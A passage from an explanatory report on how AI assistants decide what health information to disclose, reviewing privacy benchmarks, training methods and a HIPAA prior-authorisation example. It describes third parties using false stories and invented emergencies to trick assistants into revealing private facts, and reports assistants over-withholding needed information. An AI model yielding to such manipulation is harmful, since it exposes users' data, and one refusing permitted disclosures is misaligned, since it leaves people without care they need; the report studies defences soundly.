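In *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024) asked eight raters to judge whether online forms could achieve their purpose without particular kinds of personal information. The raters used a five-point scale to score each combination of 14 kinds of form, including one for booking an annual medical check-up, and 51 kinds of information, such as blood type and income.

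The researchers labelled a field necessary only if no rater disagreed. This gave 50 necessary fields, 460 unnecessary ones and 232 marked "unsure". These add up to 742 rather than 714 (51 × 14), so any percentages are approximate. Nearly a third of the combinations had no agreed answer, even though the forms were simple, with one fact per field. Where a law or regulation settled the matter, the researchers used that instead of the raters' label, which reduced the unsure fields to 185.

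Raters sometimes disagreed because they knew different things. One rater said a piece of identification was unnecessary for a US card application, which was technically correct because non-citizens can use other documents. The other raters may have been thinking of the usual applicant.

The researchers then used the labels to test several designs for a form-filling assistant. In the simplest, one language model filled in the form and left blank any field it judged inappropriate to fill. In the others, a separate check decided which fields the form-filling model would see. The most elaborate check first wrote out the sender, recipient, type of information and relevant norms, following contextual integrity. The table shows results for Gemini Ultra, a Google model.

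| Design | Unnecessary fields filled in | Necessary fields filled in correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One model, told to withhold | 21% | 79% |
| Separate yes-or-no check | 3% | 82% |
| Separate check using contextual integrity | 1% | 87% |

These assistants had not learned from the raters' labels. When the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt, the simplest design filled in more necessary fields (91%) but also far more unnecessary ones (54%). With the contextual integrity check, adding five examples led to fewer necessary fields and more unnecessary ones being filled in. A few examples seem to change how willing a model is to share without improving its judgement of what to share.

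The researchers also tried to match the preferences of one rater, who wanted to share less than the others. With a prompt describing these preferences, the assistant filled in none of the fields on the check-up form that the rater considered unnecessary, down from 20%. But it also filled in only 25% of the necessary fields, down from 50%, so the clinic would probably have had to ask for the rest.

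### How far people agree about messages

Messages are harder to judge than forms. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) recruited 599 people through Prolific, an online research platform, to compare pairs of messages that AI agents had written for invented tasks. Participants marked whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something relevant, then chose the message they preferred. They had to explain their answers.

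In one task, an aid worker asks an agent to email a logistics officer the names, family sizes and registration numbers of households that need extra food rations. All three annotators preferred a message that contained only these facts to one that also included medical notes on the children's malnutrition and a mother's swollen legs.

Across the dataset, two annotators gave the same answer about leaks 78.4% of the time and about omissions 75.8% of the time. The figures look similar, but people could often agree about omissions by chance, because annotators marked only 16.5% of messages as leaving something out. Two people who marked messages at random at that rate would agree on 0.165² + 0.835², or 72.4%, of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

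κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the kappa scale, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was (0.758 − 0.724) / (1 − 0.724), or about 0.12, for omissions and 0.56 for leaks. People therefore agreed moderately about what an agent should not have sent, but only slightly more than chance would predict about what it should have added.

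Tamber and colleagues attribute the low figure mostly to how rare omissions were. The annotators also saw only the task and the two messages, not the records the agent had read, so they could notice a missing fact mainly when the other message included it. Showing them the records might improve agreement, but they would still lack medical knowledge, and many people would not realise that a clinic planning an injection should be told about a blood thinner.

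### Reinforcement learning on invented cases

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) applied this method to disclosure in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*. Lan's doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), describes the method in detail.

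Real examples with reliable labels are scarce, so the researchers had GPT-4 invent them:

1. They combined a type of task, such as writing an email, with a domain, such as healthcare, and a principle, such as sharing only what is proportionate to the task.
2. GPT-4 turned each combination into several short scenarios, and listed the types of information that the task required and those that the agent should withhold.
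3. GPT-4 added names, specific facts and a conversation, then picked out keywords for each required and restricted fact.

This produced 729 examples. The researchers used 590 for training, 66 for choosing the best version of the model and 73 for the final test.

The reward is the share of required keywords in the answer minus the share of restricted ones:

R = (required keywords present / all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present / all restricted keywords)

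The model must also write out its reasoning before its answer, and an answer in the wrong format scores −1.

Suppose the knee appointment requires three facts (name, phone number and insurer) and the restricted list contains two (the HIV test and the antidepressants). An answer that gives the name, phone number and HIV test includes two of the three required facts and one of the two restricted ones, so its reward is 2/3 − 1/2, or about 0.17. The table compares it with three other answers.

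| Answer | Required part | Restricted part | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed facts and nothing else | 3/3 | 0/2 | 1 |
| Name, phone number and HIV test | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.17 |
| All five facts | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0 |
| No facts | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0 |

Training compares the model's answers to the same task. The average reward here is 0.29, so the model becomes more likely to write the first answer and less likely to write the other three, including the one that scored 0.17. Another term in the calculation penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

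The formula scores sending everything and sending nothing as equally bad, so a model can't do well by refusing. But it gives every restricted fact on a list the same weight, so revealing an HIV test carries the same penalty as revealing a dental appointment. The penalty also shrinks as the list gets longer. It is 0.5 for revealing the HIV test here, but would be only 0.1 if the list contained ten restricted facts.

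### Results and transfer to PrivacyLens

Lan reports results for six small models, and the table below shows four of them. The first two columns of figures show how often a model's answer contained every required keyword and no restricted one. The other three columns show leakage on PrivacyLens, the earlier benchmark of agents' tasks, counting only answers that a judge rated as helpful.

| Model | Fully correct, before training | Fully correct, after | PrivacyLens leakage, original model | With a prompt to reason about privacy | With the prompt and training |
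|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5% | 73.4% | 52.1% | 46.6% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 31.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% | 48.4% | 52.4% | 45.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 44.4% | 34.4% |

The transfer to PrivacyLens is the more impressive result, because its tasks have longer contexts than the training examples and, unlike them, involve using tools. Helpfulness scores stayed close to those of the original models, but about three in ten helpful answers still leaked something.

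PrivacyLens also has faulty labels, according to Tamber and colleagues. In one case, a user asks an agent to email a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation. The benchmark's list of sensitive items includes the dates she is available and her questions for the doctor. An agent that withheld them would get a better leakage score but fail to do what the user asked.

Tamber and colleagues found problems in Lan's training data too. In 28 of the 729 examples, the same value appears on both the required and the restricted list, so the model gains and loses reward for the same words. About a tenth of the restricted entries, such as "202", are four characters or shorter and could match unrelated text. Paraphrase is a bigger problem, because an assistant could avoid the words "HIV test" by writing "a test for the virus that causes AIDS", which tells the receptionist just as much.

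Lan acknowledges that keyword matching is coarse but defends it as simple and auditable. This is a real advantage, since anyone can recalculate a reward and see why an answer received it. But the trained model is not transparent in the same way.

### Training on human judgements

Tamber and colleagues replaced the keywords with their annotators' judgements. During training, the model writes four messages for each task, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs. The copy's prompt includes what the annotators said about two earlier messages for the same task. A message's reward is its average margin over the other three, with a penalty if it is much shorter than the two earlier messages.

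They compared this method with Lan's keyword reward and with a separate scoring model trained to predict the annotators' judgements. The table shows results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small model from Nvidia, on 200 tasks not used in training. A message is "clean" if it neither leaks nor omits anything.

| Training | Leaked | Omitted something | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
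| Keyword reward | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Scoring model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge that sees the annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The keyword reward and the scoring model reduced leaks partly by making the assistant withhold more of what the recipient needed. An assistant is likely to get worse at whatever its training does not measure, which probably explains the scoring model's effect. Its developers had left omissions out of its training because annotators marked too few of them to provide a reliable signal.

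The judge that saw the annotations gave the best overall result, but two-thirds of the model's messages still had a fault. GPT-5.5, which received none of this training, wrote clean messages 63.2% of the time. It was one of the two models that judged the messages, which may have raised its score, but the gap is large. General ability seems to matter more than this training, at least for small models. Neither group trained a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much these methods would improve a leading one.

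### Reading a model's activations

Another approach looks inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, trained a simple classifier to recognise activations that occur when someone is trying to obtain information they should not have. It multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight, adds the results and flags the request if the total reaches a threshold:

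a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ ≥ τ

In longer conversations, the filter also tracks how the activations change from one turn to the next. Someone might ask about a patient's hospital visit, then about the patient's medicines, then about why the patient takes them. Each question could seem harmless on its own, but the changes in activations may add up in the direction the classifier has learned to associate with improper requests.

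In the main test, a hospital's assistant was allowed to discuss a patient's policy, current conditions and most recent visit with an insurance agent, but not the rest of the medical history. On single requests, the filter caught every improper request and wrongly flagged no proper ones. Llama Guard 4, a general safety filter, wrongly flagged about 76% of the proper requests.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the 16,000 training and test cases came from only 80 differently worded requests, each paired with 200 patient profiles. The researchers made sure that no pair appeared in both sets, but the same wording could. The results for conversations are more convincing. The filter detected all the attacks in the test conversations within three turns. With the threshold set to zero, it also took at most five turns to detect two styles of attack that were not in its training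 data.

The filter is also fast, adding about 0.06 milliseconds per turn, compared with 2.8 seconds for a defence that uses additional language models. But it works only in the setting its developer trained it for. The patterns for the insurance task and a scheduling task were almost unrelated, and a classifier trained on harmful requests in general never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance task. Accuracy also fell when the researchers fine-tuned the underlying model, so a hospital would need to retrain the filter after an update. A hospital that rents a model over the internet usually cannot see its activations.

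NeuroFilter's biggest limitation for need-to-know disclosure is that it detects improper requests, not excessive answers. Such a filter would have had no reason to flag the patient's request at Holy Redeemer, for example, because the mistake was in what staff sent. A developer could perhaps train a similar classifier on the assistant's own drafts, but Das and Fioretto did not test this.

### Unforeseen tasks and free text

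Learning is most useful where contracts are weakest, as with the summer camp request that no developer foresaw. The PrivacyLens results suggest that training on a few hundred invented cases can carry over to quite different ones. Tamber and colleagues' models also improved on CIMemories, which tests assistants with long-term memory. On that test, the Nemotron model revealed fewer facts it should have withheld (25.4%, down from 33.4%) and included slightly more of the necessary ones.

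A trained model can also rewrite a sentence that mixes needed and unneeded facts, such as the note that mentions both a knee and a miscarriage, something a rule about fields cannot do alone.

### Reasons, guarantees and disputed answers

A hospital may have to justify a disclosure, for example when it shares an entire record. Lan's models write out their reasoning, which looks like a justification. But the reward depends only on whether some reasoning is present and which keywords the answer contains, so a model could receive full reward for reasoning that was poor or unrelated to its decision. The reasoning may help a reviewer spot a mistake, but the hospital should not treat it as a reliable record of why the assistant sent something.

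Training also doesn't guarantee that an assistant will judge correctly. Mistral-7B had the best result in Lan's test and still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. Mistakes in a trained model are harder to correct than mistakes in a contract, because after retraining the model, a developer has to test whether the mistake is gone and whether new ones have appeared.

More data would probably reduce these errors, but it can't settle cases where informed people disagree. Suppose 60% of orthopaedic specialists would include last year's knee scan in a booking message and 40% would leave it out. An assistant that always follows the majority will match a randomly chosen specialist only 60% of the time, however much data it learns from. If its developer trains it on the majority's answer alone, it will send the scan with as much confidence as it sends the patient's name.

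A developer can avoid this by keeping the disagreement in the training data. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues let their assistants answer "ask the user", and counted this as correct when raters were unsure about a field. With Gemini Ultra, the assistants tended to be less certain about the fields that divided the raters, so a capable model's confidence may already give some indication of which cases are disputed. Asking the patient works well if the dispute is about how much privacy they want, but less well if the specialists disagree about whether the scan is useful, because the patient is unlikely to know.

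## When should an assistant believe a recipient who asks for more?

The recipient of a disclosure usually understands its own task better than the sender does. An orthopaedic clinic, for example, probably knows better than the patient whether last year's knee scan would help. But the recipient may also ask for more than it needs, because a full record saves it a second request or because it has a purpose it has not mentioned. An assistant that believes every request lets recipients set their own limits. If it never believes them, a clinic may inject the patient's knee without knowing that the patient takes a blood thinner.

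### Reasonable reliance

HHS dealt with this problem when it wrote the Privacy Rule. According to the commentary on Bricker Graydon's website, many providers argued insurers should have to limit what they ask for, and some said requesters know best what they need. A few wanted both sides to have a duty, which would create "internal tension". HHS gave both sides a duty but let the sender accept some requesters' judgement of how much is necessary. It calls this "reasonable reliance" and sets out the conditions in 45 CFR 164.514(d)(3)(iii).

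| Who asks | What a hospital needs before relying on the request | HHS's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A public official | A statement that the information is the minimum necessary, for a purpose that 45 CFR 164.512 permits | Hospitals may feel pressure to comply with officials |
| Another covered entity, such as an insurer | Only the request | The requester must limit its own requests |
| A professional who works for the hospital, such as its lawyer | A statement that the information is the minimum necessary | Hospital staff should not have to second-guess professional judgement |
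| A researcher | Documents such as an ethics board's approval | The documents describe what the research needs |

In all four cases, relying on the request must be "reasonable under the circumstances". If an insurer says it is reviewing one knee injection but asks for the patient's obstetric history, the request does not fit its stated purpose, and the hospital should probably question it.

The reason for believing officials is the weakest, because it is only that hospitals are under pressure to comply. That pressure may justify protecting a hospital from blame, but it is not evidence that the official needs the information. An insurer's legal duty and a lawyer's expertise, by contrast, make their requests more likely to be accurate.

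HHS also lets a hospital rely on a request from another covered entity's business associate, because the associate's contract with that entity must limit what the associate requests. This is the closest match in HIPAA to a request from another company's AI agent. If a vendor runs an agent for an insurer under such a contract, a hospital could rely on the agent's request for the same reason.

### Why the sender has the last word

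A hospital never has to rely on a request. HHS says the sender "always retains discretion" to decide what is necessary, and the HITECH Act also leaves that decision to the sender.

One argument for this arrangement is that only the sender can see the record. An insurer that asks for "all notes on the knee" does not know that one of them mentions a miscarriage. Disclosures under the standard are also mostly voluntary, since it exempts those required by law. HHS told commenters that a hospital can decline to send anything if it finds removing unneeded information too burdensome.

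If a hospital and an insurer disagree about how much information the insurer needs, they have to negotiate, according to HHS's *Is a covered entity required to apply the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary standard*. Some commenters asked for a formal way to resolve such disputes, but HHS did not want to intervene in an existing conflict over how much insurers ask for. The hospital makes the final decision, but it may have less control in practice than the rule gives it, because an insurer can delay payment until it gets the notes.

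### What an assistant can rely on

A sender can more easily justify believing a recipient's claim to need more when it knows who is asking, the recipient has a legal duty to ask for no more than it needs, and someone can penalise the recipient for breaking that duty. Often none of these conditions holds when the sender is a patient's own assistant.

| Support | An insurer asks a hospital | A clinic's website asks a patient's assistant | Another company's agent asks a patient's assistant |
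|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Usually, through known contact details | Partly: the web address identifies the site, but not always who runs it | Often only the agent's own claim |
| Legal duty to limit the request | Yes | Not under HIPAA | Not under HIPAA |
| Liability for asking too much | HIPAA penalties | Only under other laws | Only under other laws, and the responsible company may be hard to find |

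Under the regulation in the eCFR, a covered entity must limit its requests to the minimum necessary only when it asks other covered entities. A patient is not a covered entity, so a clinic has no such duty when it asks a patient's assistant for information. A hospital's own assistant has more reason to believe an insurer that asks it for records, because the insurer does have the duty.

Of the safeguards that help a hospital trust a requester, identity checks are the easiest for an assistant to copy. Before a hospital discloses anything to someone it does not know, it must verify who they are and what authority they have, even if the disclosure is for treatment. According to HHS's account, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, organisations commonly did this by sending records to a recognisable organisational address, or by calling the requester back through the main switchboard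 of the requester's organisation instead of a direct number. An assistant could similarly look up the clinic's website or phone number itself and ignore any contact details in the message.

An assistant may know who is asking for information without knowing why. In January 2026, Epic, which supplies electronic record software, and several health care organisations sued Health Gorilla, which runs a network for exchanging records. They allege that Health Gorilla and other companies used fictitious providers, shell websites and fake provider IDs to make requests look as if they were for treatment (MedCity News, 2026). The suit concerns nearly 300,000 patients' records, and Health Gorilla denies the allegations. Because a provider's requests for treatment are exempt from the minimum necessary standard, a hospital that believes a false claim of treatment will see no need to limit what it sends.

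According to King & Spalding's *Navigating Recent Developments in the Health Information Technology Sector*, the national frameworks for exchanging records leave the vetting of requests to networks such as Health Gorilla, which must ensure that their members' requests have a medical purpose.

It is also unclear who is liable when a stated purpose is false. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems* quotes an Epic spokesperson as saying that Health Gorilla pleaded a "lack of actual knowledge" of wrongdoing. Epic responds that Health Gorilla had a responsibility to know why others were taking the data. *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Epic dropped its claims that SelfRx, which manages chronic conditions, had retrieved over 100,000 records for financial gain. SelfRx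 said it did not know who had taken the records. If large organisations struggle to establish who took records and why, an assistant should not rely on the threat of liability to deter a stranger from lying.

### Choosing the facts before contact

In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) showed how easily a recipient can exploit an assistant's trust. They gave language models invented user profiles with fields such as medications, age and religious beliefs, and tasks such as booking a restaurant table or answering questions before a doctor's appointment. A third party then asked for one field at a time, either plainly or with a false account of the situation that made sharing that field seem appropriate.

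An ordinary assistant sees the user's whole profile and the third party's message together, so a false account can influence its decision about what to share. AirGapAgent divides the work between two models:

1. The first model, M, receives the user's task t and the full profile U, and selects the facts the task needs: M(t, U) = U_min.
2. The second model talks to the third party. It sees the task, the third party's question and U_min, but not the rest of the profile.

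The third party's messages never reach the first model, so they cannot affect what it selects. Conseca, which writes a policy for each task, uses a similar separation. The table shows the results for multiple-choice questions on the easier fields and tasks.

| Model | Private facts protected: ordinary assistant, plain question | Ordinary assistant, false account | AirGapAgent, false account | Appropriate facts shared: ordinary assistant, plain question | AirGapAgent, plain question |
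|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

A single message with a false story made each ordinary assistant reveal most of the private facts. AirGapAgent prevented most of this, but it also refused legitimate requests more often. With Gemini Ultra, the share of appropriate facts that the assistant failed to provide rose from 1.1% to 11.3%. With GPT-4, that share rose by less than one percentage point, but it was already a fifth without AirGapAgent.

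The protection was weaker when the assistant had to answer in its own words. Across all fields and tasks, AirGapAgent with Gemini Ultra protected 84.2% of private facts when the recipient gave a false account, compared with 31.3% for the ordinary assistant. Some leaks happened because the first model selected facts it should have left out, including 37% of the names that the task did not require. The second model could also infer facts it had never received, such as a person's gender from their email address.

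The first model needs a specific description of the task. When the researchers gave it only a general area, such as "health care", average protection against plain questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. A broad purpose therefore weakens this design much as it weakens the minimum necessary standard.

These models are old, and some newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8 in Lee and colleagues' tests, are harder to fool. AirGapAgent's separation has the advantage of not depending on recognising a lie. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) considers longer conversations, in which a recipient adapts its requests to the assistant's replies. The separation should hold there too, because no message from the recipient can add a fact to the selection.

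### Training against an opponent

A developer can also train the assistant to be more careful. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that deal with someone whose interests conflict with the user's. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 revealed the user's budget and lease constraints to the other side.

During training, the assistant replies to a second language model that plays the opponent. The opponent cannot see the user's private facts and tries to work them out from the conversation. Another model compares its guesses with the real facts and calculates the leakage:

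L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is how fully the opponent recovered fact i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the fact's severity, from 1 to 3. The assistant's reward is R = U − 0.5L, where U is how well the reply advances the user's task, from 0 to 1.

Suppose an assistant is negotiating a payment plan for a patient's knee surgery. It holds two private facts about the patient, the most they can pay each month (severity 3) and the date they start a new job (severity 1).

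| Reply | U | L | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully advances the task and reveals neither fact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fully advances the task but reveals the start date | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Fully advances the task but reveals both facts | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Makes a little progress and reveals neither fact | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Refuses to negotiate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This reward favors success over secrecy, since revealing everything can score higher than slow progress. In practice, though, a reply that reveals the patient's maximum would probably get a lower U, because U also depends on whether the reply protects the user's position.

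This reward also penalises a paraphrased secret that the opponent can still work out, which a keyword reward does not. When the researchers removed the guessing step and scored replies directly against the list of private facts, leakage was 22.6 percentage points higher. The next table gives the main results, with two untrained commercial models for comparison.

| Model | Leakage before training | After | Task score before training | After |
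|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | – | 65.8% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | – | 65.0% | – |

The three small models leaked much less after training and also did their tasks better. Against a different opponent, Claude Haiku 4.5, the Qwen model kept 86.5% of its reduction in leakage and the Llama model kept 82.5%, so they had learned more than how to handle one opponent. The models did not seem to protect secrets by lying more, since false or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, at similar rates before and after training. The remaining leaks typically happened when an assistant volunteered a supporting fact.

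However, the experiment does not show that a trained assistant can tell an honest request from a dishonest one. Huang and colleagues designed the disclosure tasks so that no private fact was needed, and left out cases where the law requires disclosure. An assistant could therefore do well by never revealing anything on the private list. That may suit a negotiation over a bill, where the clinic and the patient want different things, but it could be dangerous if the clinic asks about blood thinners before an injection.

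A better test would include requests that the assistant should grant. In *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026), the recipient seeks both facts that the assistant may share and facts it must protect. The main score resembles a harmonic mean of the assistant's success at sharing the first and protecting the second. This score is low if either is low, so an assistant cannot do well by refusing everything.

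### Responding to a new need

If an assistant chooses which facts to share before it contacts the recipient, it cannot take account of anything the recipient says later, such as a new plan to inject the knee. A Conseca policy has the same limitation. Staged disclosure, in which the assistant sends a fact only on request, can respond to such changes, but it works only if the recipient asks honestly.

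How much proof an assistant should want depends on the fact. Suppose sending it does b points of good if the recipient's account is true and h points of harm if it is false. If the account has a probability q of being true, sending the fact is worthwhile when:

q × b > (1 − q) × h, or q > h / (b + h)

Suppose telling the clinic about the blood thinner would do 10 points of good if the clinic's account is true and 5 points of harm if it is false. The assistant should send the information if the account is more than 33% likely to be true. If sending a Social Security number would do 1 point of good if the account is true and 99 points of harm if it is false, the account has to be more than 99% likely to be true.

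A dishonest recipient can exploit this calculation by inventing an emergency. If the assistant accepts that sending the Social Security number would do 10,000 points of good, the threshold falls to about 1%, so it would send the number even if it were 98% sure the story was false. So the assistant should not rely on the recipient to estimate the benefit. It can reasonably weigh the risk of injecting a patient who takes a blood thinner, because it knows of that risk independently.

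AirGapAgent refers requests for further facts to the user, who can approve a specific one. If a clinic asks ten appropriate questions and the assistant withholds answers at Gemini Ultra's rate of 11.3%, the user would have to deal with about one of them. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) tests a system that plans its disclosures, then shares the information, blocks it or asks the user. Across six models, the system raised the share of task sequences completed without a detected privacy violation by 22 to 55 percentage points. Letting it ask the user could increase the number of authorised tasks it completed, but left more decisions to the user.

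The user may know things the assistant does not, such as whether the doctor mentioned an injection. But a false account can fool people too, and Bagdasarian and colleagues compare these attacks to phishing. An assistant that repeats the recipient's story as fact would make the deception more convincing, so it should present the story as the recipient's claim. If the information requested is sensitive, it should first check with the clinic, using a number or website it has found independently. If the clinic confirms that it plans an injection, the patient can approve sending only the name of the blood thinner.

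## How would an assistant apply the standard to a real request?

Suppose a clinic's AI assistant has to ask a health insurer to approve a lumbar (lower back) MRI for a patient. Many insurers pay for this scan only if they approve it beforehand, which is called prior authorisation. The patient's back still hurts after a course of physiotherapy and naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The same doctor also treats her for depression and records both problems in the same notes.

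The table shows one way to divide the work between fixed rules, the assistant's learned judgement and people. The design is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | Who or what decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose and check that the standard applies | Rule | Every request for this scan has the same purpose and legal category |
| Limit what the assistant can open | Rule, with an override for staff | The clinic knows in advance which records the insurer's criteria concern |
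| Fill in the form | Rule | Each field has one correct value in a known place |
| Choose what to send from the doctor's note | Learned judgement, then a person | No rule can foresee every sentence, and a mistake could reveal the depression |
| Send the request | Rule | Software can check the address against the clinic's own directory |
| Answer a demand for the whole chart | Person | Refusing may delay the scan, and agreeing reveals her entire history |
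| Log the disclosure and delete working notes | Rule | Both should happen every time, whatever the assistant thinks of the case |

### What the insurer needs to know

BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's *MRI Lumbar Spine* lists when the insurer considers the scan medically necessary. One such case is back pain that has not responded to at least six weeks of nonsurgical treatment in the past six months. The treatment must combine an active therapy, such as physiotherapy, with an inactive one, such as medication. The insurer also wants recent, relevant office notes and any relevant earlier images. Evolent (2026), which reviews imaging requests for insurers, has the same six-week rule.

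For this patient, the criteria translate into nine facts:

| Needed fact | What it shows | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| The pain is in her lower back | Which criteria apply | Doctor's note |
| She had physiotherapy | Active treatment | Doctor's note |
| She took naproxen | Inactive treatment | Doctor's note |
| Treatment began on 5 October | It lasted six weeks | Physiotherapist's record |
| Treatment ended on 20 November | It lasted six weeks and was recent | Doctor's note |
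| She completed the course | The treatment had a fair trial | Doctor's note |
| The pain has not improved | The treatment failed | Doctor's note |
| The doctor saw her on 24 November | The note is recent | Doctor's note |
| A September X-ray showed no fracture | Result of earlier imaging | Doctor's note |

The list leaves out her name, insurance number and billing codes, which go on the form. The list would change if she qualified under a different criterion. For example, a patient who suddenly cannot lift the front of one foot may qualify without six weeks of treatment, so the insurer would need the examination findings instead of the physiotherapy dates. The assistant should therefore work out which criterion fits before it collects any evidence.

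A clinic can turn published criteria into a protocol once and use it for every patient, but someone has to keep it up to date. The South Carolina insurer lists increased muscle tone in the legs as a sign of nerve damage. Evolent replaced "increased" with "decreased" in its 2026 revision, so anyone using a protocol based on the old wording would look for the wrong sign.

### Payment or treatment

The insurer will use the information to decide whether to pay for the scan, so the request counts as payment under HIPAA, whose definition at 45 CFR 164.501 includes preauthorisation. The minimum necessary standard therefore covers both what the assistant opens and what it sends. An assistant might misclassify the request as treatment, and conclude that the standard does not apply, because the scan will help the doctor treat the patient. The clinic's software should attach a fixed purpose to the task,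 such as "decide whether the plan covers one lumbar MRI", so that neither the assistant nor the insurer can broaden it.

Some of the form is exempt from the minimum necessary standard. According to HHS's *Doesn't the HIPAA Privacy Rule minimum necessary standard conflict with the HIPAA transaction standards?*, the exemption for standard electronic transactions includes fields required only in certain situations, but not optional ones. The current standard transaction for prior authorisation is X12N 278. CMS (2026), the federal agency that runs Medicare, describes it as outdated and says only a minority of health plans use it.

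The doctor's note is probably not exempt. Hall Render points out that the attachment standards HHS adopted in March 2026 cover claims but not prior authorisation. The clinic therefore cannot argue that a standard transaction requires it to attach the note.

In April 2026 the government proposed replacing X12N 278 with FHIR, a newer standard for exchanging health records, and CMS says the proposal also covers attachments to prior authorisation requests. In August, WEDI's *CMS-0062 Proposals in the FY2027 CMS IPPS Final Rule* still described the change to HIPAA's transactions as a proposal. Even if HHS adopts the proposal, letting a clinic attach a PDF will not make every sentence in it a required data element.

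### Limiting what the assistant can open

For this task, the clinic's software lets the assistant open the patient's insurance details, the scan order, notes from the past six months of back-pain visits and physiotherapy, and earlier images of her spine. It blocks her other notes and all other patients' records. This is stricter than the law, which does not require a decision about each lookup.

The limit has to apply before the assistant reads anything. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that connections to health record systems typically give agents broad access. It argues that filtering what an agent has already seen is not enough when the standard governs what the agent may see.

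Lee and colleagues compared three ways of checking lookups in advance. They had each check allow or block 5,188 requests that a DeepSeek model had made for patients' identifying details under a strict privacy policy.

| Who checks the request | Unneeded lookups allowed | Needed lookups blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The same DeepSeek model | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

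The rule could not fail, because the researchers scored it against the same labels it used. The two models were also given the criterion for what counted as needed, and would probably do worse if they had to work it out themselves. But a rule is enough when the software already knows the type of task, as it does here. A model's check is more useful when a request arrives as free text.

Sometimes the rule will block a record the assistant needs, perhaps because someone filed the physiotherapist's record under the wrong heading. A staff member can then approve a wider search. Lee and colleagues recommend this kind of logged override because people may otherwise find ways around the block.

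No limit on document types can hide the patient's depression completely, because her doctor mentions it in the back-pain notes.

### Filling in the form

Ordinary software copies the patient's name, date of birth, member number, scan code and the diagnosis code for low back pain into the form. It leaves any optional space for other diagnoses blank.

*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) supports giving this work to code. Three commercial models wrote letters for 45 physician-validated scenarios. All three averaged above 97%, and the researchers found no invented clinical facts. But six categories of administrative content had to come from structured data outside the model.

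Code should also check whatever the assistant sends to another program. *ToolMinimize* (2026) found that agents' tool calls contained an average of 5.9 sensitive items, about 3.7 of them unnecessary. The best prompt reduced exposure by only a third, while a program that rewrote the calls before they went out nearly eliminated it in most areas, including health care.

### A note about back pain and depression

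The doctor's note of 24 November reads: "Low back pain no better after full course of physiotherapy, finished 20 November, with naproxen throughout. Missed one session when mood was very low, made it up later. Depression improving on sertraline, still upset about separation. September X-ray: no fracture."

The first and last sentences contain everything the insurer needs from the note. Although the second concerns physiotherapy, the insurer can decide without it because the patient made up the missed session and completed the course. The third concerns only her depression and private life.

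A rule that searched for psychiatric words would catch "depression" and "sertraline" but might miss "mood" and "separation". A language model can recognise all four, but it can also make mistakes, particularly late in a long task. In one case from *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), an agent mostly respected the limits while it checked a patient's identity and handled the clinical steps. It then wrote the patient's symptom, insurance type and the last digits of a payment card into a free-text summary for administrative staff.

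In this design, the assistant selects the two relevant sentences from the note, and the software sends them word for word under the label "excerpt". The assistant doesn't write a summary because the insurer asks for office notes and a summary might introduce an error. Code can confirm that each sentence appears in the original. A staff member then compares the excerpt with the full note, which should take less than a minute.

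### When the depression is relevant

Suppose instead that the patient stopped physiotherapy in the third week because she was too depressed to leave the house. The insurer accepts a documented medical reason for being unable to take part in treatment, but not "noncompliance without explanation". If the assistant leaves out the depression, the insurer could now refuse the scan.

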